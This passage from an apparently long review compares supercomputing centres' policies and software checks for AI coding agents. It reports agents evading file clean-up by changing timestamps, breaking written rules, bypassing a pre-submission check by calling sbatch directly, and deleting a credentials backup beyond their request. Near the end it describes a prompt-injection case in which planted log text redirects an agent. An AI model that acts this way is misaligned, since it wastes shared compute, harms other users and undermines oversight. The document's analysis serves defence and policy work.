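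Utah's rules are also stricter than those of the six centres in the table. Users may run only approved agents, and need approval for tool servers, subagents and any skill that can execute code. CHPC bans autonomous agents such as OpenClaw and bars external AI tools from its sensitive-data environment. It holds users responsible and also requires them to approve every command.

Other centres provide more limited guidance for agents. CSCS publishes skills that help an agent choose a partition from facts it reads on the system, and CSC has its own skills, which users must keep up to date. Aalto provides rules to paste into an agent's standing instructions, including waiting at least 15 seconds between queue checks and asking before submitting or cancelling jobs. NERSC maintains an instruction file for Claude Code but warns that the file "does not guarantee correct behavior".

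The Harvard measurements support that warning. Agents there ran computations on login nodes, put production work on test partitions and changed the timestamps on files so that automatic clean-up would not delete them. Process records can't show whether an agent had read the rule it broke, so better information might have prevented some of this, but probably not all of it. In Nagoya, agents used a software library that their own requirements banned.

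NERSC also advises users to review a plan first. Many agents offer a plan mode, in which they read the relevant files, ask questions and propose a course of action before changing anything or running a job. The user can then spot a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it. But a plan covers only what was foreseen. If a job hits its time limit, for example, the user may not have approved any of the agent's possible responses. NERSC therefore recommends reviewing Claude Code's actions during the run too.

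### When the damage comes before the blame

Leaving responsibility with users gives them a reason to set short time limits, watch their balance and read a script before an agent submits it. This can work, as when the Nagoya researchers noticed a mass submission and had it cancelled. But it depends on someone noticing in time, and RCAC warns that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them.

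Suppose an agent submits 50 one-node jobs at six in the evening, each with a bug that makes the program hang. If they all start immediately and have time limits longer than 14 hours, they will have used 700 node-hours by eight the next morning. The user is fully responsible for that usage, even though they may have been asleep for most of it.

The rule also assumes that the user can recognise a mistake. RCAC points out that people are least able to catch errors in the subjects they know least about. A newcomer who relies on an agent because Slurm is confusing is less able than an expert to check the agent's Slurm scripts, yet has the same responsibility for them.

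Much of the harm can fall on people other than the account holder. A student may be responsible for the agent, while the whole research group loses the computing time. CSCS grants time in three-month periods, so if an agent uses up a project's budget in the first week of October, the next regular reset is on January 1. CSCS also accepts no responsibility for quotas that agents exhaust or files that they delete.

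Users outside the project have even less protection. An agent that searches a large directory tree sends many small requests to the metadata server, which tracks file names and permissions. Zheng and colleagues warn that one agent can overload this server and slow it down for everyone. Filesystems limit how much a user can store but do little to limit the rate of these requests. Charges are usually based on reserved compute nodes, so the user's project isn't charged for a search from a login node. The person with the most control over the agent may therefore have little reason to notice the harm.

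Supporters of the account-holder view can reply that staff don't have to wait for the user to act. Purdue, LUMI and Aalto can all stop a disruptive agent, and CSC can end jobs that leave most of their reserved processors or memory idle. CSCS can withdraw access, a serious penalty for a researcher whose work depends on the machine. These powers work well for ending a slowdown on a login node, where staff can see the process and kill it.

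Centres' controls are weaker once the agent has submitted its jobs. Killing the agent doesn't cancel queued jobs or restore deleted files and used node-hours. If the agent runs on a laptop, as Purdue and CSC prefer, the cluster has no agent process to kill. Staff can cancel the jobs or block the account, but a block also stops the user's own work. Withdrawing access might deter carelessness, but it seems a harsh response to an honest user's first mistake, so centres may be slow to do it.

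Automatic limits work even when nobody is paying attention. CSCS's *Fair Usage of Shared Resources* describes a login node where each user may have at most five logins, 1,000 threads (strands of work that a program runs in parallel) and about 170 GB of memory. CSCS has found that coding agents and VS Code use many threads and may hit the thread limit. Much of the protection that supporters credit to existing rules comes from limits like these, and it covers only what they restrict. For example, CSCS forbids users to submit hundreds of jobs at once, but a written rule stops an agent only if the agent or its user obeys it. NERSC's new safeguards and the checks that the University of Southern California enforces on agents are attempts to use software to close such gaps.

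## The case for human approval of every action

Making account holders responsible establishes who must answer for a mistake, but often only after the damage is done. A person who approves each command before it runs has a chance to prevent the mistake. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is a detailed rule of this kind. Like the centres in the previous section, the university holds users responsible for everything an agent does under their accounts, but it also bans them from letting an agent work through a task alone.

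### What Arizona bans

Arizona defines agentic AI as an application or model that can carry out system actions for a user. These actions include running shell commands, changing files, submitting or cancelling jobs, installing software and directing other agents. In an autonomous AI workflow, such a system may act repeatedly "without individual human approval" until it reaches a goal, condition or threshold that the user has set. Arizona prohibits these workflows on its clusters and lists examples. An agent may not, on its own:

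- change code, run it, evaluate the results and repeat
- submit or resubmit jobs based on earlier results
- change a job's resource request or computing strategy and resubmit it
- start or stop processes in response to what it observes
- alter files or datasets as part of a repeated cycle of decisions
- create and direct subagents
- keep running commands until it reaches the user's objective

Because the rule uses the word "individual", a standing permission would probably break it. If a user tells the agent software to allow every sbatch command for the rest of a session, for example, nobody approves any particular job.

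Safeguards that exist only in prompts or agent instructions do not count as human oversight. A researcher who writes "ask me before submitting more than ten jobs" in an instruction file therefore still has to supervise the agent. Such supervision is reasonable, since the agents in Nagoya broke several of their written requirements. Instructions are also easy to override. *YOL-No* (Ross, 2026), a talk by a staff member at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's computing centre, gives the example of an instruction file that tells agents not to write to a shared temporary directory. With one command, a user can create a second file in a subdirectory that tells the agent to ignore the first.

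### When an assistant becomes an agent

Arizona still allows most uses of AI on its cluster. It encourages researchers to train and run models under its ordinary rules, and they may host a chatbot on a compute node. The agent rules apply only when a user lets a language model execute commands, so the same model can be a chatbot or an agent.

Coding assistants may explain and write code and edit files under the user's direct supervision, as long as the user controls execution and job submission. An assistant becomes an agent when the user permits it to run commands or submit jobs independently. Claude Code could therefore be an acceptable assistant but become part of a banned workflow if the user turns off its approval prompts.

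The University of Arizona's documents differ on which commands a person must approve. The policy's list of researchers' duties requires explicit approval for "consequential" commands, meaning those that affect jobs, processes, data, permissions or system resources. The web page requires it for any system command. A file search changes nothing and looks harmless, but it can overload the shared filesystem. That is a good argument for the stricter wording, though it means many more interruptions.

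### One tuning loop under the policy

Suppose the researcher with the heat program now wants an agent to make it run faster on two nodes. Under the stricter wording, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | What the agent may do | What the researcher must do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Read it and suggest a change | Approve any shell command this needs |
| Edit the code | Make the edit under supervision | Review the change |
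| Compile | Run the compiler after approval | Approve the command, and move a heavy build to a compute node |
| Write the job script | Draft it | Check the nodes and time limit |
| Submit the job | Run sbatch after approval | Approve this particular job |
| Read the output | Explain the result and propose a next step | Approve any shell command this needs |
| Resubmit | Run sbatch again after approval | Approve the new job separately |

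The agent can still do most of the work. Each attempt needs at least two approvals, one to compile and one to submit, so ten attempts need at least 20.

If the researcher goes home and lets the loop continue, the loop matches several of the banned examples, because the agent is changing code, judging the results and submitting new jobs with nobody approving any of these actions. A compute budget wouldn't make this acceptable, even if the scheduler enforced it, because the definition depends on approval and makes no exception for small or capped jobs. Arizona does ask users to limit jobs, processes and resource use where they can, but in addition to supervision. The Nagoya runs would have broken this policy however few points they used.

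The ban doesn't seem to cover an ordinary script that resubmits a job with a longer time limit, because no AI chooses the next step. An assistant may even write that script, as long as the researcher controls when it runs.

### Why a centre might insist on approval

Arizona's first reason is that agents can behave unpredictably and get around safeguards. A person can read an ordinary script before it runs to see what it will do, but an agent's later commands depend on earlier results, so no one can check them until the approval prompt appears.

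Agents also act quickly. Ross worries that an agent told to "run at scale" might submit 10,000 separate jobs. NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* tells users not to let agents run commands automatically on shared systems, because a person might catch a runaway submission loop, a recursive delete or a job that would use a large part of the allocation. A person can often see these mistakes in the command or job script. Approval helps less when the request looks normal and the fault is in the program, such as a bug that makes it hang.

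Other people on the machine also bear some of the risk, without having agreed to it. According to MIT CSAIL, when an agent can't log in and keeps trying, a security program can block its network address for two minutes, then double the block each time the agent triggers it again. The tenth block would last about 17 hours. Colleagues who share a workstation or an office's internet address with the agent lose access too. A person who had to approve the second or third identical login attempt would probably stop and fix the connection.

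The last reason is that staff can struggle to work out what happened. Koch (2026), in *Research Computing Facilitation*, reports that agents obscure what is running on the login node. Koch, who leads user support at the Wisconsin centre, describes a user who asked staff to check a particular credential service. Koch doubts that any user would have thought of that alone, and warns that by the time such a request reaches staff, it may no longer describe the original problem. With approvals, at least one person has seen each command, though they may not remember it.

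Koch's account also weakens the argument for special rules. Long before agents existed, researchers overloaded login nodes and ran commands they didn't understand, and Koch finds that agents have mostly made these problems happen faster or on a larger scale. So far, the centre has responded by working on system limits and user education.

Some form of approval has wider support. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 100 participants, mostly from US Department of Energy facilities. The participants agreed on a "co-pilot" design, in which agents have read-only access by default and a person approves consequential steps. For shared computing, they recommended that a person approve the agent's plan before it acts. This is looser than Arizona's rule, since one approved plan can cover many commands. The participants were giving their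 judgement as practitioners, many of whom work with accelerators and other costly instruments, and they did not test approval against other kinds of supervision.

### Stopping an agent before asking why

Arizona's staff may end an autonomous workflow and its jobs immediately. They may also act when they see behaviour "consistent with" an autonomous or poorly supervised agent, even if they can't yet tell what the user intended. When practical, they then contact the user to find the cause. Repeated or serious violations can lead to temporary or permanent limits on access.

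Letting staff stop a suspected agent makes sense when it is flooding the scheduler at two in the morning and its user is asleep. But staff may not be able to identify an agent from its behaviour. The policy covers any AI software that works through a university account, even on a laptop, where staff can't see the agent, and a researcher's own resubmission script could produce similar commands. If staff stopped that script by mistake, the researcher might lose a few minutes of computing, or several days if the program had not saved its progress. The power is easiest to justify when the activity is already harming other users, because staff would need to stop it whether a person, a script or an agent had started it.

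### Narrower restrictions

CHTC, the Wisconsin centre where Ross and Koch work, focuses its advice on what agents do on its login nodes. It recommends using agents to prepare and troubleshoot jobs, but tells users not to let them run the scientific calculation there. That work must go through HTCondor, the centre's scheduler. Users should review commands before an agent runs them and must not leave it unattended "for long periods", which seems to allow short unattended sessions. CHTC originally marked this advice as a first draft and has since removed that label without changing the recommendations.

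Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, is more concerned with where data goes. On its cluster, it bans AI tools that send prompts, data or even usage statistics to outside servers. The ban covers editor extensions such as Claude Code when a user connects over SSH, because they then run on the cluster. This rules out most commercial agents there, even closely supervised ones. Models that run entirely on internal machines are generally acceptable, so an agent that uses one could comply. Approving each command would not give the same protection as the ban, because the agent sends its prompt to the model before it proposes a command.

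Fred Hutch recommends that AI tools write workflow files, which describe a series of computing steps, instead of submitting or managing jobs directly. A person can then review the whole workflow before it uses shared resources, and other researchers can rerun it later.

Some computing centres mainly restrict where agents run. Clemson's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start agents on a compute node and forbids rapid loops of Slurm commands. Clemson also tells users to review an action as if a person had proposed it, but allows limited tasks without interaction, such as summarising logs. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) requires all AI-assisted work to run on compute nodes and charges it to the user's allocation. Its rules for AI tools don't mention approval.

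Practice varies a lot. Utah bans OpenClaw, while Simeon's *Running a Personal OpenClaw AI Assistant on Engaging* gives users of an MIT cluster instructions for installing it. In May 2026, Clapham, of the Wellcome Sanger Institute in England, asked other cluster administrators how they were handling the risks, in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* Clapham concluded that centres were split between isolating agents, refusing them and "advancing with hope as a strategy".

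### The loop that makes agents useful

The main objection to Arizona's policy is that it bans the most useful thing an agent can do. The Rashid Lab, which publishes a guide to cluster computing, calls the cycle of submitting, monitoring and fixing jobs "the biggest HPC time-saver". An unattended agent could repeat that cycle about 37 times in ten hours overnight, at the median cycle time of 16.3 minutes measured at Harvard. In Arizona, it would have to stop at the first command that needed approval and wait until morning.

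Frequent prompts can also undermine the supervision they are meant to provide. Ross describes a user who grows tired of approving harmless commands and turns the prompts off.

A centre can reply that much of the loop can run without an agent making every decision. Suppose the researcher wants to try 12 combinations of settings for the heat program. The agent can write one script that runs all 12, and the researcher can read it and submit it before going home. If each run uses two nodes for at most ten minutes, the whole set can use no more than four node-hours. This approach follows Fred Hutch's advice, and Arizona's rules appear to allow it. It works well when the researcher knows in advance which settings to try, but badly for debugging, because all 12 runs may fail for the same reason and the script can't correct it.

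Researchers can also run the agent unattended on other machines. Arizona's policy applies to its shared research clusters, so an agent could work overnight on a lab's own workstation and use the cluster only for larger tests that someone has approved. Testing on the workstation would catch many ordinary bugs but miss faults that appear only across many nodes. Code tuned for one GPU may also be slow on another.

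These replies show that an agent can keep much of its usefulness when its actions need approval, but they don't justify applying the rule to jobs of every size. Arizona requires approval for a ten-minute test on two nodes as well as for a production run on 100. For the small test, the time a researcher spends on approval is probably worth more than the computing it protects. A centre could exempt small jobs, but it would then need a reliable way to check the size and number of an agent's requests before they reached the scheduler.

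## The case for automatic checks before a job is submitted

Software can calculate a job's maximum charge from its script in a fraction of a second, and can do this for every job an agent submits overnight. It can also check whether the account exists, whether the partition allows the requested run time and whether the project has enough allocation left. A person asked to approve the job has to know these things already or look them up.

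Supporters of automatic checks therefore want software to examine each request before it reaches the scheduler. The software would allow routine requests, refuse those that break a rule, and send a person only those that are large, unusual or hard to undo. A ten-minute test on two nodes could start at once, while a production run on 100 nodes would wait for the researcher's approval. The agent could debug all night with small jobs, which Arizona's policy prevents, and the researcher would get few enough approval requests to read each one properly.

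Such a check can be a fixed rule with no language model in it, so that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of agents outside supercomputing, defines it as a function:

check(tool, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

If the check rejects a request, the request never runs, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result and can change its plan. The designer also has to decide what happens when the check itself crashes. In that study, the request then goes through, so that a bug in the check doesn't block legitimate work. On a shared cluster, the same choice would leave other users unprotected until somebody noticed the fault.

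Three systems from 2026 apply fixed rules to different parts of an agent's work. A system from the University of Southern California (USC) checks the agent's commands, LARA-HPC checks the inputs of a simulation, and Diamond Agent checks the size, cost and destination of a job.

### The layer at the University of Southern California

CARC, USC's computing centre, offers Claude Code and Codex on its Discovery and Endeavour clusters. Its staff have installed a three-part safety layer on the login and compute nodes, and it takes effect without any setup when a user starts either program.

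- **A rules file.** The model reads it in every session. It describes the filesystems, the storage quotas, the difference between login and compute nodes, and how to check a Slurm account and partition before submitting a job. CARC calls this part guidance, because the model may not follow it.
- **Fixed settings.** These list actions that the agent software always allows, always refuses or always refers to the user. Only administrators can edit the files, so users can't loosen the settings in the supported software. Staff have also turned off the mode that skips approval prompts.
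- **A live check.** A script called precheck.sh runs before the shell and file actions that the agent proposes. It reads the command or path and answers block, ask or allow.

Anthropic says Claude Code applies its "deny" rules before its "ask" rules, so it refuses an action that matches both without asking the user. The live check uses a hook, the feature the Nagoya group used to keep its agents working. Claude Code passes the proposed command to a script, which returns a decision before the command runs. A sample script in Anthropic's documentation blocks any command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it.

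A fixed list can't handle rules that depend on context. For example, mpirun, which starts a parallel program, belongs on a compute node but can slow a login node for everyone. The live check can account for where the agent is running and whose files a command would affect. Together, the settings and the live check treat common actions as follows.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
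| Edit a file, or run a routine git or module command | It goes ahead without a prompt |
| Run an ordinary Python script on a login node | The user must approve it |
| Submit a job with sbatch, or publish code with git push | The user must approve it |
| Start mpirun, a Jupyter server or other heavy work on a login node | The check blocks it and tells the agent to use a Slurm job |
| Run a destructive command on another group's project directory | The check blocks it, even if the file permissions would allow it |
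| Read private SSH keys, or write to system files | The settings refuse it |

If the researcher from the earlier examples used an agent on Discovery to submit the heat job, the agent software would pause at sbatch and show the script. The researcher could check the account, partition and resources, and Slurm would receive the job only after the researcher approved it. The live check records every result in an audit log, including when it allows an action without prompting the researcher.

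A person therefore still has to approve every job submission, from a ten-minute test to a run on 100 nodes. USC's layer removes the prompts for harmless edits, which may keep users from tiring of approvals, but an unattended debugging loop would stop at its first job. For jobs, the result is close to Arizona's rule, except that software enforces it.

CARC tested the live check in two ways. An automated program sent it hundreds of simulated actions, without carrying any of them out, and confirmed that each got the expected answer. Then, during a maintenance period, staff ran the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster. The simulated actions show that the check works as intended in the cases its developers thought of. The live scenarios were more realistic, but because staff adjusted the rules in response to them, they are weaker evidence of how the check handles situations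 nobody anticipated. Neither test measured whether login nodes slowed down less often, or users lost fewer files, once the check was in place.

The main gap, which CARC acknowledges, is that users can install their own copy of the agent software. CARC says a firm boundary across the whole cluster would also need controls on the network and on credentials. RCAC withdrew Purdue's settings because of much the same problem. The vendors' own controls only partly solve it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. USC puts its Codex permission rules among the requirements, the stronger option. That probably works well for researchers who use the software the centre supplies, but less well for someone determined to avoid the prompts.

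Like most sandboxes, the live check also doesn't cover the commands inside a job once the researcher has approved it.

### How LARA-HPC tests a simulation before running it

A job with the right account, a sensible time limit and a careful user's approval can still fail in its first minute because an input is missing. A dry run, in which a program reads its inputs and prepares a calculation without carrying it out, is meant to catch this kind of error.

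In *LARA-HPC*, Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) built a system around the dry run in BigDFT, a program that calculates the properties of molecules and materials from the behaviour of their electrons. They argue that even a 95% success rate would be too low for an agent on a supercomputer, because failed runs waste compute and each new attempt has to wait in the queue.

The agent has no shell on the supercomputer and works through remotemanager, a Python package on the user's computer. The researcher writes a template for the job script and leaves a few blanks for the agent to fill in. The sample template for Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe, fixes the project, the queue and a two-hour time limit. The agent chooses only the number of nodes, the processes per node and the threads per process. If it chooses 10 nodes, the job can use at most 20 node-hours. The template doesn't cap the number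 of nodes, though, so the queue's limit has to cap it.

The remotemanager package then writes the script, copies the files, submits the job, waits for it to finish and fetches the results and error messages. It uses the same access as any researcher, so the computing centre doesn't need to install anything.

A set of ready-made tools would be safer still, but Dawson and colleagues found it too restrictive for research. For example, calculating the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms takes matching calculations for the molecule and for each atom. A researcher may then want to repeat them with a different approximation or a finer grid, and each variation would need its own tool or a more complicated one. LARA-HPC therefore lets the agent write new code, which must pass these steps before submission:

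1. The system checks that the code is valid Python.
2. It checks that the code uses BigDFT's functions correctly.
3. It runs the code in BigDFT's dry-run mode. BigDFT reads the inputs, builds the grids and other data it would need, and estimates the memory, but stops before the main calculation.
4. If a step fails, the agent receives the error message, corrects the code and tries again.

In one example, the agent tried to find a water molecule's centre of mass with a function that BigDFT doesn't have. After the dry run failed, the agent found the right function in the documentation. Dry runs also catch missing inputs, such as the positions of the atoms. In another example, the code was valid but gave a hydrogen atom a spin setting that requires at least two electrons. Hydrogen has only one, and BigDFT's error message included both numbers. A check of the job script alone would have missed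 this mistake.

The largest example was a calculation of how strongly a water molecule binds to a titanium dioxide surface. The combined system had 291 atoms and would have needed about 197 GB of memory at its peak on a single process. The user planned to run it on Fugaku with four processes per node. Each node had about 26 GB of usable memory, or 6,656 MB per process. The agent used two dry runs to find a suitable number of nodes.

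| Nodes | Processes | Peak memory per process | Fits within 6,656 MB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 6,935 MB | No |
| 10 | 40 | 5,473 MB | Yes |

The agent recommended 10 nodes. Without the dry run, a job on eight nodes might have waited in the queue and then run out of memory. But ten may not be the smallest number that works. The total memory was about 220,000 MB in both runs, so a job on nine nodes would need roughly 6,100 MB per process and would probably fit too. To save compute, the agent should have tried nine.

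The dry run skips the main calculation, so it can't show whether that calculation will reach a stable answer or hang halfway through. BigDFT's version estimates memory, not running time, so someone still has to choose the time limit. Dawson and colleagues also point out that code can pass a dry run and still use a weak method, use more computing resources than necessary or answer the wrong question. They plan to have a separate agent review the code for such problems but have not yet fully built that stage. If the simulation program's developers haven't written a dry-run mode with clear error messages, the agent also has little to learn from.

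The examples show convincingly that a dry run can catch errors that would otherwise waste a job, but not how often it does. The paper doesn't report a success rate, the total compute saved or a comparison with an agent without a dry run. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes with BigDFT's functions. But even an excellent programmer finds it hard to guess how much memory a calculation on 291 atoms will need, so the memory estimate should stay useful as models improve.

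### How Diamond Agent decides where a job may run

LARA-HPC can show that a job needs 10 nodes, but it doesn't check whether the user has enough compute budget for them or whether another machine would be better. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that makes these decisions for a researcher with accounts on several supercomputers. A single agent, which can stay on the researcher's own computer, sends all its jobs through the service.

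The agent requests a range of processors rather than a fixed number. The minimum is what the program needs to run correctly, and the maximum is the point beyond which more hardware would not be expected to help. The agent also gives ranges for GPUs, memory, nodes and running time, and lists requirements such as the type of processor. The researcher can write this description or let a language model draft it. The model also records how confident it is, but every draft has to pass the same rules regardless.

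The service then considers each place where the job could run. The formula for the acceptable placements is:

F = { c : Rⱼ(E, c, X) = 1 for every j, and K(c) ≤ Bₛ }

- c is one possible placement, meaning a particular supercomputer, partition, account and job size.
- E is the agent's description of what the job needs.
- X is the latest information about the supercomputers, such as how many GPUs are free.
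- Rⱼ is one of the fixed rules, and it equals 1 if the placement passes.
- K(c) is the predicted charge.
- Bₛ is the amount that the user allows this task to spend at site s.

The rules fall into nine categories: the user's authorisation, blocked partitions, the processor type, the GPU and its memory, available capacity, the wall-time limit, container support, limits on the user, and credit at the site. A placement that fails even one rule is excluded.

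Suppose the researcher has a GPU version of the heat program that can use one to four GPUs. It would take three hours on four GPUs or five hours on two. Site A has four available GPUs and Site B has two, and both charge one credit per GPU-hour.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Job size | 4 GPUs for 3 hours | 2 GPUs for 5 hours |
| Fixed rules | All pass | All pass |
| Predicted charge | 12 credits | 10 credits |
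| Credits the user allows | 10 | 20 |
| Acceptable? | No | Yes |

Only Site B is acceptable, so the job goes there. If the researcher raised the limit at Site A to 15 credits, both would be acceptable, and the service would choose the one with the earliest estimated finish:

time to finish = time in the queue + running time + time to prepare the software

If the job had to wait four hours at Site A, it would finish there after seven hours. If it had to wait half an hour at Site B and setting up the software took another half-hour, it would finish there after six hours, so the service would still choose Site B.

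The predicted charge depends on the predicted running time, which can be wrong. If the program hung at Site B with an eight-hour wall-time limit, it would use 16 credits instead of 10.

Passing all the rules also doesn't make a request sensible. Xie and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions for three small tasks, and the service accepted all of them. The service starts from the stated maximum and reduces it only if there isn't enough capacity, so a generous maximum leads to a large job. This worked well for a data-preparation task, which finished in 42 seconds on 64 processor cores, compared with 226 seconds on four. For a task that ran a trained model on one GPU, the service reserved 16 cores when two would have been enough, and the extra cores saved only two seconds. A training task would have finished in 58 seconds on one GPU but took 345 seconds on four because it had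 to wait for them.

### Waiting without a running agent

Agents often waste time and model fees by repeatedly checking on a job. With Diamond Agent, the agent submits the job, receives a reference number and can then shut down.

1. A separate program, called the Task Orchestrator, monitors the job without using a language model.
2. When the job ends, fails in a way the orchestrator can't handle or reaches a milestone the agent asked about, the orchestrator stores a record of the event.
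3. The service restarts the agent with a short summary that includes the job's new state, where to find the results and what the agent may do next.
4. The agent reads the results it needs and decides on the next step.

The service may send the same event more than once, for example after a fault. Each event has its own number, so the software can recognise a duplicate and avoid waking the agent twice.

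Xie and colleagues tried this with two agents. Claude Code trained an image model on one supercomputer and slept for 37 minutes, and Codex did a similar task on another and slept for 84. Neither agent checked its job's status while the job ran. Checking every five minutes would have taken 8 model calls for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Sleeping saves model fees, but the service still has to query the supercomputers. Over 27 hours, it collected information roughly every three minutes, making about 29 requests each time across four machines. The sbatch option that waits for a job to end would also save the model calls, so Diamond Agent's advantage over that option is that the agent can shut down completely and later resume the task with its history intact.

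While the agent sleeps, the orchestrator can decide, within set limits, to retry a failed job, extend its time limit or move a waiting job to another supercomputer. In one test, a connection to a supercomputer failed, and the orchestrator submitted a replacement job elsewhere 34 seconds after it detected the problem. It cancelled the original once the connection returned. If the original had started running in the meantime, both jobs could have counted against the project's compute budget.

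### What the trial on four supercomputers measured

The main trial used Delta and DeltaAI in Illinois, Anvil at Purdue and Vista in Texas. In each of 19 rounds, Xie and colleagues sent the same job to several partitions within seconds and compared the service's choice with the partition that finished first. The 83 jobs did no calculation and only waited for three or five minutes, so the trial mostly measured how well the service predicted queues.

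| How to choose a machine | Chose the fastest | Median delay compared with the fastest | Median time to finish | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use Delta | 0% | 42 seconds | 227 seconds | 1,422 seconds |
| Use the shortest queue | 47% | 4 seconds | 322 seconds | 738 seconds |
| Diamond Agent's estimate | 47% | 4 seconds | 196 seconds | 817 seconds |

The paper emphasises a roughly tenfold drop in median delay, but that drop is 38 seconds. The difference in means matters more. Always using Delta took about ten minutes longer per job on average than following Diamond Agent's estimate, mainly because a few jobs got stuck in long queues. Choosing the shortest queue did about as well as using the full estimate, with a slightly better mean. The trial is good evidence that checking current queues before choosing a machine helps, but weak evidence that this particular formula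 is needed.

All of this concerns speed. The trial's only reported deliberate test of the rules was a request for at least 200 GB of memory per GPU, which no site could provide. The service rejected the request at every site and gave a reason for each. That is useful, but an impossible request is one of the easiest to refuse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the service doesn't isolate the user's code, which runs with all of the user's permissions.

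### Who controls the checks

| | USC's layer | LARA-HPC | Diamond Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The commands and file actions an agent proposes | The code, the simulation's inputs and its memory needs | Access, hardware, time limits, site policy and predicted charge |
| What decides whether a job goes ahead | The user's approval | The validation steps | The fixed rules and the user's credit limit |
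| Who can change the rules | Centre staff | The researcher, for the template, and BigDFT's developers, for the dry run | Whoever maintains the service's site profiles, and the user for credit limits |
| What it does while the job runs | Checks the agent's other actions | Waits for the job and collects results and errors | Monitors the job, can cancel it, and wakes the agent |

Who can change the rules matters most to other users of the machine. LARA-HPC's templates are fine for protecting a group's own allocation from its own agent, but a computing centre couldn't rely on them to protect everyone else, because a researcher can rewrite one in a minute. USC's staff control the rules, so the centre gets more assurance, at least for people who use the supported software. Diamond Agent is somewhere in between, because it can enforce its rules on every job that passes through it, but its users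 also have ordinary accounts on the same supercomputers and could submit jobs directly.

None of the three stops a running job for wasting compute. LARA-HPC and Diamond Agent can tell when a job has ended, but a hung program looks the same to them as a working one. The best protection against hung jobs is still a short wall-time limit.

### How well checks catch bad requests

The best measurements of safety come from *ASCEND*, the system in which an agent on a laptop submits jobs to a cluster. Its developers built an optional pre-submission check and tested it on 30 requests that broke a rule. Some violations were simple, and others were hidden, for example inside a job's name or after six megabytes of filler. The check rejected 29 requests and correctly held the other for a person's approval, because that request was for 10 node-hours and the limit for automatic approval was 8.

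The check also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate requests. All three contained text warning against a forbidden action, and the check looked only for certain words, so it couldn't tell a warning from a command. With so few requests, the true rate of false refusals could be anywhere from about 8% to 48%. An agent can often reword a comment and try again, but frequent false refusals would annoy users and tempt them to avoid the check.

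A second experiment compared ASCEND's agent with an ordinary coding agent that had the same documentation about the cluster. Each prepared five job submissions, twice. Both got all ten right, although the ASCEND agent had received no feedback from the check. The initial score was ten to six in ASCEND's favor, but the grading program had unfairly penalized ordinary shell scripts, and the difference disappeared once the developers corrected it. This result supports Purdue's view that good documentation prevents many mistakes. Checks are still needed, mainly to stop the requests that an agent gets wrong despite the documentation.

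The 30 bad requests were also tested without an agent or a scheduler. In practice, ASCEND's agent could bypass the check by using sbatch directly, and it did so in all four scientific projects the paper describes. *Magnolia* (2026), an agent system for computational chemistry, has a similar weakness. Its agent is instructed to check the input files before every job, but the submission tool accepts jobs that haven't been checked. LARA-HPC avoids this problem because its agent cannot reach the supercomputer without going through the check.

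Even a check that nobody can bypass may miss a large total made up of small requests. Under ASCEND's limit of 8 node-hours per job, an agent could submit 50 jobs of 7 node-hours each and use 350 node-hours without needing approval. Neither ASCEND nor Diamond Agent yet adds up the compute used by all the jobs in a longer piece of work, though a limit on that total is a stated goal of both.

An experiment that gave the same tasks to agents with and without an enforced check, and counted the harmful requests that got through, would settle the matter. ASCEND's developers have designed one with 16 tasks but have not run it in full, because the unchecked agent might disrupt other people's work. To do so, they would need a private queue or a separate test cluster.

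The scheduler is the only place every job has to pass through, whether it comes from USC's supported software, a private copy of Codex or a person, so a check there would be much harder to avoid. But the scheduler identifies each job only by the account holder's name, so it would have to apply the same rules to people and agents unless the centre first found a way to tell them apart.

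## The case for giving agents their own identity and limits

A user's account is a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to do, because it carries permissions for all of that person's work, and debugging one program needs only a few of them. Centres have long tolerated the extra permissions because people mostly stick to what they set out to do. Supporters of separate identities would give an agent only the permissions its current task needs, under an identity distinguishable on the cluster from its user's.

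The case for giving agents their own identity and limits holds even when there is no attacker. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four agents received a casual request to clean up a directory of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the four also deleted a backup with the only copy of a live system's credentials. An agent with permission to delete only temporary files could not have deleted that backup.

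### Why the account is the wrong unit

Zheng and colleagues want centres to recognise agents as a separate kind of user, and want agents to become "facility-aware tenants" that consider the burden their requests place on everyone else.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that neither the process nor the account is the right unit of accounting for agents. Suppose a centre wants to slow down an agent that is searching a huge directory tree. A limit per process would reset with every command, because each command runs as a new process. A limit per account would also throttle the user's legitimate parallel job, and one user may be running several agents. A limit attached to the agent would avoid both problems. The centre would also have to send the agent a message it can act on, such as an instruction to wait or combine its requests, because an agent that receives only an error may retry and add to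 the load.

Agents need quick results from short test jobs, so a centre could move these jobs up the queue. But an agent could then split a long calculation into five-minute pieces, saving its progress after each one, and run all of it at test priority. The scheduler would need to limit the use of this priority and withdraw it from agents that abuse it. If an agent has no identity separate from its user's, the user loses the priority too.

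In return for these limits, the cluster could give agents better information. It could notify an agent when a job changes state, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking the queue, and it could describe each type of GPU in enough detail for the agent to choose a suitable one. The proposal is based on the load that Zheng and colleagues measured at Harvard, but they have not built or tested any of these interfaces.

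### An agent redirected by a log

Jie Li of Texas Tech University makes the security argument in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026). Li describes the "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials but has strayed from its task because of something it read. This happens through prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a file, log or web page for instructions.

In Li's example, a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent reads a log in which somebody has planted instructions, follows them, and opens project B's files or submits an unrelated job. Because the researcher is allowed to do both, the cluster permits every step and records it as the researcher's ordinary activity. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, not a password or administrator privileges.

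Li lists five kinds of place where such text can enter:

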